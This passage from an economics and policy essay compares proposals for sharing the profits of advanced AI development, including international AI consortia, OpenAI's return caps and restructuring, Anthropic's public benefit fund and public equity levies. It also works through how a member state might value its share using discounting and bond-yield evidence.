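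Members might wait a long time for a surplus under *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The institution would at first release its models openly, so that companies anywhere could use them for free. Once models became too dangerous to release, it would license them to approved companies in return for research funding. It would sell access directly only when the security risks were extreme, and the think tank expects there could be a surplus for members at that stage.

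The members' income would therefore depend on how dangerous they judged their own models to be. Government representatives on the governing board could raise revenue by deciding that a harmless model was too risky to give away. Two independent boards of experts would advise them, which would make a false claim of danger harder to defend, but the governments would make the final decision.

It is doubtful that such an institution could pay for itself. Juijn and colleagues consider having the EU borrow the money, and accept that the institution would then need a solid plan for repaying it. A loan of 35 billion euros over ten years at 3 percent would cost about 4 billion euros a year. The lenders would be paid before the members, so a moderately successful institution might never pay a dividend.

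The blueprint recommends making the institution a Joint Undertaking, on the grounds that EU law lets such a body distribute profit if its board agrees. The 2021 regulation described earlier forbids this, so a CERN for AI would need its own founding regulation.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, also propose sharing profits without setting percentages. Their consortium would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI, and every country could join. They expect its first products to be scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, which it could give to all members because copying information costs almost nothing. Profits would come later, if the consortium built safe general-purpose systems, and members would share the gains "equitably".

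"Equitable" could mean several things. The United States has 4.2 percent of the world's people and 26 percent of its economic output, according to Bostrom. The table applies three rules, each of which its supporters might call equitable, to the United States and to a country of 10 million people with an average income of 2,000 dollars.

| Rule for dividing 3 trillion dollars | United States | Poor country of 10 million |
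|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per country | 15.5 billion | 15.5 billion |
| Equal amount per person | 126 billion | 3.75 billion |
| In proportion to economic output | 780 billion | 0.5 billion |

In the ordinary year every figure would be a hundredth as large. Even the rule that most favours the United States would give it half of what it gets under MacAskill's treaty. The United States would also have to stop its own companies from developing advanced AI. It would be unlikely to accept an equal payment per country unless it became very frightened of the technology. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether their plan is politically feasible.

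To reconcile including every country with keeping the research secure, the plan would let many countries join the ban on outside development but admit few people to the most advanced research. Profit-sharing suits this arrangement because a country can receive money without having access to the model. Customers might fare worse, because the plan sets no limit on prices and the consortium would have no competitor to undercut it. Countries that stayed outside would receive nothing and would face export controls on AI chips.

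### Access in place of dividends

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on independence than on profit. It addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and industries that cannot individually match American or Chinese spending. These countries risk either depending on foreign AI or falling behind without it. By pooling their computers and researchers, they could build models that no foreign government could switch off.

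The plan, which experts at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and many other institutions wrote, would give members licences and cheap, guaranteed access. The founders would decide whether members receive equal rights to the models or rights in proportion to their contributions. Abecassis and colleagues propose no dividend, no return cap and no payment to non-members.

Equal rights would not produce equal gains. Suppose the example project licenses its model at cost, and companies in A, B and C earn the 30 billion dollars the project could have earned. If A's companies take 60 percent of that profit, B's 30 percent and C's 10 percent, they earn 18, 9 and 3 billion. C invested 20 billion dollars, a fifth of the capital. If its government taxes company profits at 25 percent, it collects 750 million dollars a year. In the largest outcome it collects 75 billion, compared with the 600 billion it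 would have received as a dividend.

Scaling the licences to contributions would not help C much. One company's use of a model does not limit another's, so a smaller licence only prevents some firms from using software that already exists. The project could charge every company the same fee and divide the income in proportion to investment, which would give C a return even if its AI industry was small. Still, C's government might reasonably accept less money in exchange for AI that its hospitals and army could always rely on.

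A finance ministry might ask why it should pay for a new model when companies give good ones away. Abecassis and colleagues say the best open models are about three months behind the best closed ones for some abilities. They reply that the licences for open models can forbid military or commercial uses, and that governments will probably stop companies from releasing models once these become dangerous enough. These points make a persuasive case for a secure supply, but they also imply that the project could charge very little while good free models remained available.

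The cost of catching up is another uncertainty. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost 6.6 billion dollars and the leading computing cluster 20.6 billion. The example project could afford both. But they also cite forecasts of clusters costing hundreds of billions by that year. If those are right, members would have to keep contributing for years before their companies gained anything.

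*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining cheap access with a commercial business. National AI companies and laboratories from countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan would form a Public AI Company to train models for all of them. The national partners would adapt and run the models at home, much as national airlines fly Airbus aircraft. The models need not be free. Tan and colleagues would start from existing open models, but they point out that open source is a way to produce software and not a business model.

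Governments could buy equity in the company, promise to be customers, or provide data and computing power. The plan does not settle how the profit would be divided, because it leaves the company's legal form open. In a merged company, shareholders would receive dividends in proportion to their stakes. A co-operative would more likely pay its members according to how much they used it. In a loose federation, each partner might keep whatever it earned in its own country.

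Each country could also choose to regulate its partner as a public utility. A regulator would let the partner charge enough to cover its costs and earn an approved return on its data centres and other infrastructure. The partner would have to offer everyone affordable access. If the partners owned assets of 100 billion dollars and were allowed to earn 8 percent, they would receive 8 billion a year however valuable the AI became. Customers would gain the other 22 billion in the ordinary year and 2,992 billion in the largest outcome. Intelsat's rules had a similar effect, but its investors set their own rate of return.

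This protection might not extend to customers abroad. A Canadian regulator has a strong reason to hold down prices for Canadians but little reason to do so for Kenyans, so a windfall could come mainly from customers in countries that had no share in the company. Tan and colleagues suggest that regulators could require the partners to spend part of their earnings on public data, payments to the creators of cultural works or civic uses of AI. This spending would probably also benefit people at home first.

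The utility model is also harder to apply to AI than to water pipes. Because models age quickly, Tan and colleagues suggest letting the partners recover their costs in two or three years. If they did so in three, customers would have to pay about 33 billion dollars a year for the assets, before any return. If demand were weaker than the regulator expected, either prices would rise or the partners would lose money.

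Tan and colleagues worry most about politics, because each government will want contracts and jobs for its own companies, whether or not this helps the product. They propose starting with about four laboratories, avoiding permanent national quotas and agreeing in advance on conditions for closing the company if it fails. These are sensible precautions, but a government that had paid for a quarter of the company would probably demand something like a quota anyway.

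They also give an example of public support without public ownership. The Finnish start-up Silo AI used Finnish and EU supercomputers before AMD bought it in 2024 for 665 million dollars. A public stake of 10 percent would have brought in 66.5 million dollars. However, a newcomer may be unable to earn even an ordinary year's profit. In mid-2025, the chatbot from Mistral, France's leading AI company, had less than 4 percent of the French market, while ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world market.

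### Shares that anyone can buy

Under Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy their shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Rival governments could also invest. The model needs no joint organisation. It is the easiest of the six plans to start, since Alphabet and Meta are already publicly traded and no legislature has to approve a 50-billion-dollar contribution.

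The host country benefits first, through taxes. At the American federal rate of 21 percent, the company would owe 6.3 billion dollars on a taxable profit of 30 billion, and 630 billion on 3 trillion. If it paid out the rest, a foreign government with 20 percent of the shares would receive 4.7 billion or 474 billion. An untaxed treaty organisation would pay the same investor 6 billion or 600 billion. Bostrom acknowledges that this is a reason for other countries to prefer an organisation like Intelsat.

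The remaining profit would go to people who could afford shares. The richest 1 percent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. If they also owned half of the company, they would receive nearly 1.2 trillion dollars in the largest outcome, or about 15,000 dollars each. Everyone else would receive an average of 150 dollars, with most of the money going to the better-off among them. In the ordinary year, the average would be about 150 dollars for the richest 1 percent and 1.50 dollars for everyone else.

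Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. A project owned by the United States alone would have a coefficient of 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake.

This is a strong argument against nationalising AI in the United States but a weak one against a broad joint project. If a project's benefits are spread equally over a fraction *p* of the world's people and nobody else gets anything, its score is 1 − *p*. A project whose member countries have a tenth of the world's population would score 0.90, about the same as Bostrom's company, and one whose members have a third would score 0.67. These figures assume that governments share the money equally among their citizens, which few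 would do. Bostrom's estimate leaves out the taxes that would spread the company's profits more widely.

Bostrom also suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest. If the company were worth 1 trillion dollars, a poor country of 10 million people could buy 0.01 percent of it for 100 million dollars. After American tax, the country would receive 2.4 million dollars in the ordinary year and 237 million in the largest outcome. Under MacAskill's treaty, it would receive 9.6 million or 965 million without investing anything.

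Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the host country not to seize the company. Bostrom proposes that the United States promise not to nationalise it or impose punitive taxes on it. The company could place data centres abroad, and a group of foreign governments could hold keys that let them shut down its computers if enough of them agreed. Wealthy and influential Americans who owned shares would also have reason to oppose a seizure.

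The promise about taxes would work against Bostrom's other argument, that taxes would give some of the gains to people who own no shares. A 60 percent tax on the largest profit would raise 1.8 trillion dollars, some of which could go abroad as aid, but foreign investors would see the tax as the confiscation they had feared. Before the company sold its shares, the host country would need to announce the highest rate it might charge on a windfall, so that investors could allow for it in the price they paid.

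## Return caps and equity pledges at AI companies

Bostrom's model would let shareholders keep whatever the company earned after tax. From 2019 to 2025, by contrast, OpenAI limited what its investors could receive and promised everything above the limit to a non-profit. It abolished the limit before it had a windfall to share. Most newer proposals would give the public a fixed percentage of the shares instead.

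### Multiples and yearly rates

A return cap can limit an investor to a multiple of its investment or to a yearly rate, and how the two compare depends on how long the money takes to arrive. A hundredfold return equals 58 percent a year if it arrives after ten years, but only 26 percent if it takes twenty.

| Total return | Yearly rate over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
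| 2 times the investment | 15% | 7% | 4% |
| 10 times | 58% | 26% | 12% |
| 100 times | 151% | 58% | 26% |

In the example project, a hundredfold cap would limit the members' dividends to 10 trillion dollars on their 100 billion, and a tenfold cap would limit them to 1 trillion. With windfall profits, the members would reach the higher cap in three years and four months and the lower one in four months. At the ordinary profit of 30 billion a year, they would need 333 years to reach the higher cap and 33 years to reach the lower one, so neither would have much practical effect.

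The example treaty's 30 percent cap resets each year, so members would always have some financial interest in keeping the project profitable. Under a tenfold cap, A would lose that interest after four months of windfall, although its companies and ministries might still want to use the system.

A yearly cap also needs a rule for years when the project pays no dividend. If members could carry the unused allowance forward with compound interest at 30 percent, after ten years they would be entitled to almost 1.4 trillion dollars, including their original capital. Otherwise, they would lose 30 billion dollars of permitted dividends for each year the project reinvested its profit, and would probably oppose reinvestment.

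Members could avoid a cap set as a multiple of their investment by reinvesting their dividends in the project. Members that received $1 trillion under a tenfold cap could invest it as new capital and claim another $10 trillion. Selling shares creates a similar problem if the buyer gets a new cap based on the price it paid. The treaty should therefore tie the cap to the money originally invested, whoever owns the share, and set a much lower cap for reinvested dividends.

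### Why a low cap can deter investors

An investor that wants to earn 10 percent a year over ten years needs to get back, on average, about 2.60 dollars for each dollar invested. If the project either reaches the cap or loses everything, the chance of reaching the cap must be high enough to produce that average.

| Cap | Chance of success the investor needs |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 26% |
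| 3 times | 86% |
| 2 times | No chance is high enough |

A return cap that is generous for a project likely to succeed can be far too low for a risky one. This is a good reason to offer the first investors a higher cap than later ones, who know more about whether the technology works.

The example project could also succeed modestly. Suppose again that it has a 1 percent chance of the windfall and a 30 percent chance of the ordinary profit, and that each would last ten years. The table shows the members' total dividends, in addition to the capital they would recover if the project succeeded.

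| Billions of dollars over ten years | Ordinary outcome | Windfall | Average, including failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 300 | 30,000 | 390 |
| 100 times the investment | 300 | 10,000 | 190 |
| 10 times the investment | 300 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 30 percent a year | 300 | 300 | 93 |

With a tenfold cap, the members would risk 100 billion dollars for dividends that averaged 100 billion over a decade, with a 69 percent chance of losing everything. Few private investors would accept that. A member that ignored the windfall would expect 90 billion in every row, so the cap would deter only members that included the windfall in their estimates.

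### OpenAI's hundredfold cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and raised 137 million dollars in cash donations. OpenAI (2024) recounted that by 2019 it estimated building AGI would take about 10 billion dollars, more than donors would give. It therefore created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and said it would negotiate a cap with each investor in advance. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money. Employees' returns also had a cap, and the non-profit would own everything above the caps.

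At that multiple, TechCrunch calculated, an investor that put in 10 million dollars could receive 1 billion. The first round raised a little over 100 million dollars, so its investors could receive a little over 10 billion in total. TechCrunch reported concerns that the new structure might make OpenAI no different from other AI start-ups. OpenAI answered that success would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed investors and employees. Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars later that year. The same multiple would have capped its return at 100 billion, but OpenAI has not published the terms.

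OpenAI expected to give later investors lower multiples as the risk fell. But according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects the evidence, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the post appeared. At that rate, a hundredfold cap would become 249-fold after five years and 619-fold after ten. An investor whose stake grew by less than 20 percent a year would move further from the cap every year, so the public might never receive anything.

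In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees. In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to replace this capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. It said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional equity.

Altman gave another reason in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published that May. He wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. This is a weak reason for removing a cap on windfalls. If competition kept profits modest, investors' returns would never reach the cap. Investors would benefit from its removal only if one company became extraordinarily profitable, which is the case the cap was meant for.

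The argument about raising capital is stronger. Each investor's cap could be different, which made the shares harder to value and trade. The caps could also affect a company that was merely very successful. If an early investor bought in when OpenAI was worth $2 billion and later share issues halved its stake, its holding would be worth 100 times what it paid once the company was worth $400 billion. That return would be huge for the investor but far smaller than a windfall on the scale of gross world product.

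Some evidence suggests that investors cared about the cap. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal experts, non-profit representatives and former OpenAI employees, cited reports that recent investments depended on removing it. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. The timing fits OpenAI's explanation but does not show that SoftBank would have refused a high cap.

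### What the foundation received

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' interests. Every shareholder now owns the same type of stock. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent, then worth about 130 billion dollars, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

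The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The number of shares will depend on how high the price is by then, with a higher price bringing more shares, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

Before the change, the non-profit reportedly owned about 2 percent of the equity and all the profit above the caps, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly what the foundation gave up. For illustration, suppose the caps totaled 1 trillion dollars. The new column leaves out the warrant.

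| Total paid to all owners | Non-profit's share under the old terms | Foundation's share under the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 10 billion | 130 billion |
| 1 trillion | 20 billion | 260 billion |
| 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 520 billion |
| 10 trillion | 9 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the restructuring leaves the foundation, and through it the public, better off unless a windfall pushes total payments above about 1.35 trillion dollars. If only the first and last outcomes were possible, the old terms would be worth more on average as long as the larger outcome had at least a 2 percent chance.

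Not For Private Gain reaches a similar assessment. It considers the final terms much better than OpenAI's first proposal, which would reportedly have given the non-profit a stake worth about 30 billion dollars. But it thinks the stake and warrant under the final terms are unlikely to match the expected value of what the non-profit held before. It considers any shortfall a loss for the public, to whom OpenAI had promised the money.

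The group also worries that the warrant rewards speed. A tenfold rise in the sixteenth year would come too late, so the foundation has a financial reason to prefer fast growth before then. The foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it might hesitate if a delay could mean the foundation misses out on many shares. The old right to profits above the cap also rewarded growth but had no deadline.

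The new terms can produce money sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI board chair Taylor (2025) announced that the foundation would first commit 25 billion dollars to curing diseases and protecting society from AI risks, but gave no timetable. In 2026 the foundation promised 1 billion dollars to expand its grant-making, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Reintroducing a cap after that would take away potential returns that thousands of new shareholders had paid for.

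### Anthropic's 5 percent fund

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, never announced a return cap. In October 2026, shortly before its initial public offering, it promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund could give to charities or directly pay groups such as workers harmed by AI. It cannot use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

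Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported that the fund had received almost 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each. The Associated Press' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* had reported in October that shareholders still had to approve the fund after the sale.

The board can first add to the fund's stake when the price reaches 124.50 dollars, though it can choose to add nothing at this or any later step. The prices for the later steps are less clear. If each is 50 percent above the last, a tenfold rise in the company's value would include five steps and could bring the stake to 15 percent. If each step adds half the original value, the same rise would include 18 steps and could bring the stake to 41 percent. The first reading seems more likely, because under the second the fund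 could own the whole company after its value rose about 25-fold.

Anthropic will also own the fund. It chose a limited liability company, which has more freedom and can disclose less than a charitable foundation. An American foundation must normally pay out at least 5 percent of its assets a year, which would be about $4 billion on $80 billion, but Anthropic's fund has no minimum. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by Boston 25 News, described the announcement as more a statement of future intention than a present action. A separate trust with its own managers would be a much firmer commitment.

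Anthropic's founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and the company matches employees' donations of shares. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) puts the combined pledges at roughly 20 percent of the company. TechCrunch, cited by UA.News, estimates that employees may have pledged about 23 billion dollars and that the company's match could be about 53 billion. However, the donors choose the causes, so these gifts could benefit quite different people from those the public would choose.

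As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has some legal protection if it gives up profit for its mission. But experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when helping the public becomes expensive.

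### Shares for the American public

Altman and other OpenAI executives have proposed that every leading American AI developer give 5 percent of its equity to a public fund, according to Finance.ua. They modeled the fund on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays dividends to the state's government and residents. It is unclear whether other companies would agree. Finance.ua notes that the plan could improve OpenAI's relations with the White House and reduce political opposition to AI.

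A June 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a 50 percent levy on AI companies, collected as shares for the US government. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on the work of creators, so citizens should share the wealth. Zuckerman reports that President Trump has also talked of "giving back something to the public". His interest makes some form of public ownership more plausible than it would be with support from the left alone.

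Suppose the leading developers were together worth 5 trillion dollars. A 5 percent stake would be worth 250 billion, or about 735 dollars for each American. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value a year, each person would receive about 29 dollars a year. A 50 percent stake would be worth about 7,350 dollars per person and pay 294 dollars a year. Norway's oil fund holds more than 390,000 dollars for each citizen. These figures assume that the levy would not reduce the companies' value, but investors would pay less for shares if they expected the government to take half of the company.

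The wording of such a levy affects how much of the company the government ends up owning. If a company with 100 shares gives the government 50 new ones, the government owns a third of the company. It would need 100 new shares to own half.

A joint AI project could give non-members this kind of stake instead of capping its members' returns. If non-members received everything above each cap, the example project would pay them the following amounts over ten years.

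| Billions of dollars over ten years | Ordinary outcome | Windfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the equity | 15 | 1,500 |
| 50 percent of the equity | 150 | 15,000 |
| Everything above 100 times the investment | 0 | 20,000 |
| Everything above 10 times the investment | 0 | 29,000 |

Of these options, only a 5 percent stake would pay non-members something in the ordinary outcome and still be easy for a member to accept. Combining a small stake with a high cap would serve non-members better than either alone. With 5 percent of the equity and all returns above a hundredfold cap, they would receive 15 billion dollars in the ordinary outcome and 20 trillion in the windfall.

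### Benefits outside the United States

None of these companies or politicians has promised people abroad a definite share. The Sanders levy would go to the US government, although the work of foreign writers and artists also helped train the models. An Alaska-style fund would presumably pay Americans. Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, suggested that Anthropic give its shares directly to the public, and promised one SpaceX share to every child in America.

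Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation could spend money in any country. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that everyone should share in the prosperity the company hopes AI will create. If the fund were worth 80 billion dollars and divided the money equally among everyone alive, each person would receive about 10 dollars. OpenAI's foundation plans to pay for open health data, which researchers in any country could use. But neither organisation has reserved a percentage of its money for poor countries, and a foreign government could not demand one.

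Foreign states can also buy shares. Investors in one of OpenAI's later funding rounds included Temasek, which the government of Singapore owns, and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. Their governments will benefit if OpenAI succeeds, but this option is of little use to a country with no money to invest.

### Caps that member states could remove

OpenAI's return caps lasted about six and a half years, although its investors had agreed to them in writing. The company wanted to raise more money, and humanity, the intended beneficiary, had no representative of its own who could refuse. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, came closest to filling that role. They obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI, including giving the foundation powers over safety, before agreeing not to object.

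A treaty organisation would have no such supervisor unless its members created one. As with a reinvestment mandate, a veto over changes to the cap would protect the cap only if held by those who benefit from it, such as an independent fund for non-members. The fund should also be able to demand a fair price for its consent. OpenAI's settlement is a poor guide to that price. If non-members exchanged a right to everything above a tenfold cap for 26 percent of the equity, their income over ten windfall years would fall from 29 trillion dollars to 7.8 trillion.

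The need for new capital could also force the members to change the cap. By 2025 OpenAI expected its work to require hundreds of billions of dollars and eventually perhaps trillions, compared with the $10 billion it had estimated in 2019. If the example project needed another $900 billion for a trillion-dollar training run, new investors could refuse to contribute unless the members removed the cap. The treaty could let the project offer a higher cap on new investments while keeping the existing cap on money already invested. The original members would then have no windfall to gain from the negotiation.

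States may be able to accept lower caps than private investors because they also benefit from national security and cheap access to the system. Intelsat's members accepted a regulated rate of return for decades, partly because they needed the service. But members could get around a cap, as they could a windfall clause, by taking their gains as free access, so the treaty would have to count free or discounted access towards each member's cap.

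## Valuing a share when the return could be nothing or immense

Before member C invests 20 billion dollars in the example project, its finance ministry has to decide what a fifth of the project is worth. With the same estimate of the ordinary outcome, the ministry could value that share at 321 billion dollars or 36 billion, depending only on what it assumes about a windfall.

### The formula and the example project

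To value a share, a member multiplies three numbers for each possible outcome and adds up the results:

Value = sum of (probability × payoff × worth of a dollar in that outcome)

The last number is how much a dollar in that outcome would be worth to the member, relative to a dollar today. It is below 1 if the member would be so rich that extra money hardly mattered, and above 1 if the member would be poor. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses the general version of this formula, which financial economists apply to shares and bonds. That version combines the worth of money with people's preference for being paid sooner in a single number, the "stochastic discount factor".

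Suppose C's ministry gives the project a 60 percent chance of failing, a 35 percent chance of ordinary success and a 5 percent chance of a windfall. It expects either kind of success to last ten years, so the members would receive 300 billion dollars in total from an ordinary success and 30 trillion from a windfall. If a dollar is worth the same in every outcome, the whole project is worth 0.35 × 300 + 0.05 × 30,000, or 1,605 billion dollars, and the windfall accounts for 93 percent of that.

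| Billions of dollars | From ordinary success | From the windfall | Whole project | C's fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 105 | 1,500 | 1,605 | 321 |
| Windfall 1 percent likely, ordinary success 39 percent | 117 | 300 | 417 | 83 |
| Windfall 5 percent likely, but money then worth a tenth as much | 105 | 150 | 255 | 51 |
| The same, with windfall payments honoured half the time | 105 | 75 | 180 | 36 |

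Lowering the windfall's probability from 5 percent to 1 percent removes almost three-quarters of the project's value. No AI project has ever earned a windfall, so C's ministry has no similar cases to help it judge which figure is right. Its estimate of ordinary success is much steadier, but that outcome alone makes C's share worth only 21 to 23 billion dollars, barely more than it costs.

The last row allows for the possibility that the project or its host country refuses to pay. Bostrom gives reasons to expect this risk to grow with the profits. Politicians would be tempted to seize an AI company with enormous earnings, and the company would have few defenders because it would employ few people and might be blamed for job losses elsewhere. A member should therefore assume a lower chance of being paid in the windfall case than in the ordinary one.

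None of these figures is discounted for delay. If C discounts future payments by 10 percent a year and the money arrives in ten equal yearly instalments starting next year, the 36 billion in the last row is worth 22 billion today. If the instalments start five years later than that, it is worth 14 billion, and C would lose money on average by joining.

### What a dollar would be worth after a windfall

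The assumption that money would be worth a tenth as much is reasonable if the windfall makes C itself about ten times richer and each doubling of income is equally valuable. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would grow tenfold in about nine years.

Bostrom considers a far richer future, in which one slightly generous owner of a thousand galaxies could give every living person more than they could use. Owning a share would then add almost nothing to anyone's comfort. But he also points out that people might become less generous after such a change, and that many of them care about having more than others. A share could also calm a worried country before the windfall, when promises of cosmic abundance might sound unrealistic, and this benefit would not depend on how much the share eventually paid.

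In the most extreme outcomes, money is worth nothing. Andrews and Farboodi give the examples of human extinction and a world so abundant that everyone can have whatever they want. If every windfall led to one or the other, C should ignore the windfall and value its share at $21 billion.

However, a windfall could also leave C poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden advance in AI that raises the world's total consumption by 50 percent but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by a quarter. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, designed the study and had AI agents write most of it. If households are quite averse to risk, as the model assumes, a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them after the advance as before. If C as a country were in the same position, its fifth of the example project would be worth about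 970 billion dollars, three times the first estimate.

The share would then work like insurance. In Chen's model, investors buy AI shares partly because the shares pay well when AI has made the investors worse off. If the advance has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, investors pay 26.5 times the yearly dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. At 0.1 percent, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8. The possibility of extinction weakens the effect, because a payout is worthless to investors who have died. If a fifth of such advances killed everyone, then at a 1 percent yearly chance AI shares would cost 1.7 times as much as other shares for the same dividend, down from twice as much.

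These prices come from assumed values, so they do not measure how likely investors think the advance is. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but that growing company earnings explain part of the difference. Prices are high in the model because households cannot buy founders' stakes and other private holdings, which would protect them best, so they bid up the few AI shares they can buy. A joint project could sell governments a kind of protection that the stock market does not offer. Countries whose workers compete with AI and whose citizens own few AI companies would gain the most from it. Member A needs it least because it already has a strong AI industry.

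Chen's formula can also fail to produce a finite price. If the advance multiplied total consumption by ten but cut households' share of it to a twentieth, their consumption would halve, and they would be willing to pay any price for AI shares. In the model, taxing the AI owners and giving the money to households restores a finite price. A 30 percent tax would leave households with 3.5 times their original consumption, even after very large losses to waste and fraud. If C had a reliable right to such a payment, it would have much less reason to buy a large share of the project.

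### What interest rates reveal

Markets might seem to offer a better estimate of the windfall's probability than a ministry's guess. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, recommend watching real interest rates, the returns on safe loans after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Borrowers must then offer higher rates to attract savings. In the simplest case:

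r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ measures impatience, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending between years. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A dollar due in ten years would be worth 82 cents today at the lower rate and 7 cents at the higher. A ministry that used the higher rate should not also reduce the worth of a windfall dollar, because the rate already reflects how much richer people expect to be.

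To test the link, Chow and colleagues compared interest rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth, using survey data from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The direction was consistent, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. In theory, rates might also not rise if people cared only about their income relative to others', or if AI kept producing new goods that they badly wanted to buy.

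In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

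Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but we can learn little from them about a probability as small as 5 percent. Suppose investors saw a 5 percent chance that within ten years AI would make money worthless, through either abundance or extinction. They would pay about 5 percent less for a ten-year bond, which would raise its annual yield by only half a percentage point. A 1 percent chance would raise it by a tenth of a point. Ordinary news about inflation or government debt can easily move yields by more than the 0.4-point difference. Yet raising the assumed probability from 1 to 5 percent increases the value of the example project from 417 to 1,605 billion dollars.

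Changes in yields around AI news might be more informative than the level of yields. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the change from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and then did the same with 30 days on each side. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds. To check for coincidence, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that the chance of a result this extreme by luck was 3.9 percent for the shorter period and 13.2 percent for the longer one.

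The falls came mainly around the 17 releases at which users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer, which is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if the theory is right, the average release lowered the yearly probability of extinction or total abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases that adds up to 3 points, so investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 3 percent a year. That belief should have added about 3 points to real interest rates, but the ten-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, so some other explanation seems more likely.

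Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possibilities, including that AI might enrich people who save most of their income and put it in safe bonds, or improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human work and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. In an earlier model by Maresca, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), competition for wealth before AI arrives pushes interest rates up instead. A ministry that relied on either model would be relying mostly on that model's assumptions about who gains from AI.

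The result also depends on which releases are studied. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied 47 models and separated those anyone could download from those companies kept private. Bond yields fell by about a tenth of a point around releases of private models and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains differently, but Björkegren could not rule out that other news coincided with the releases. With so few releases to study, C cannot get a usable probability of a windfall from bond yields.

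### What share prices and forecasts reveal

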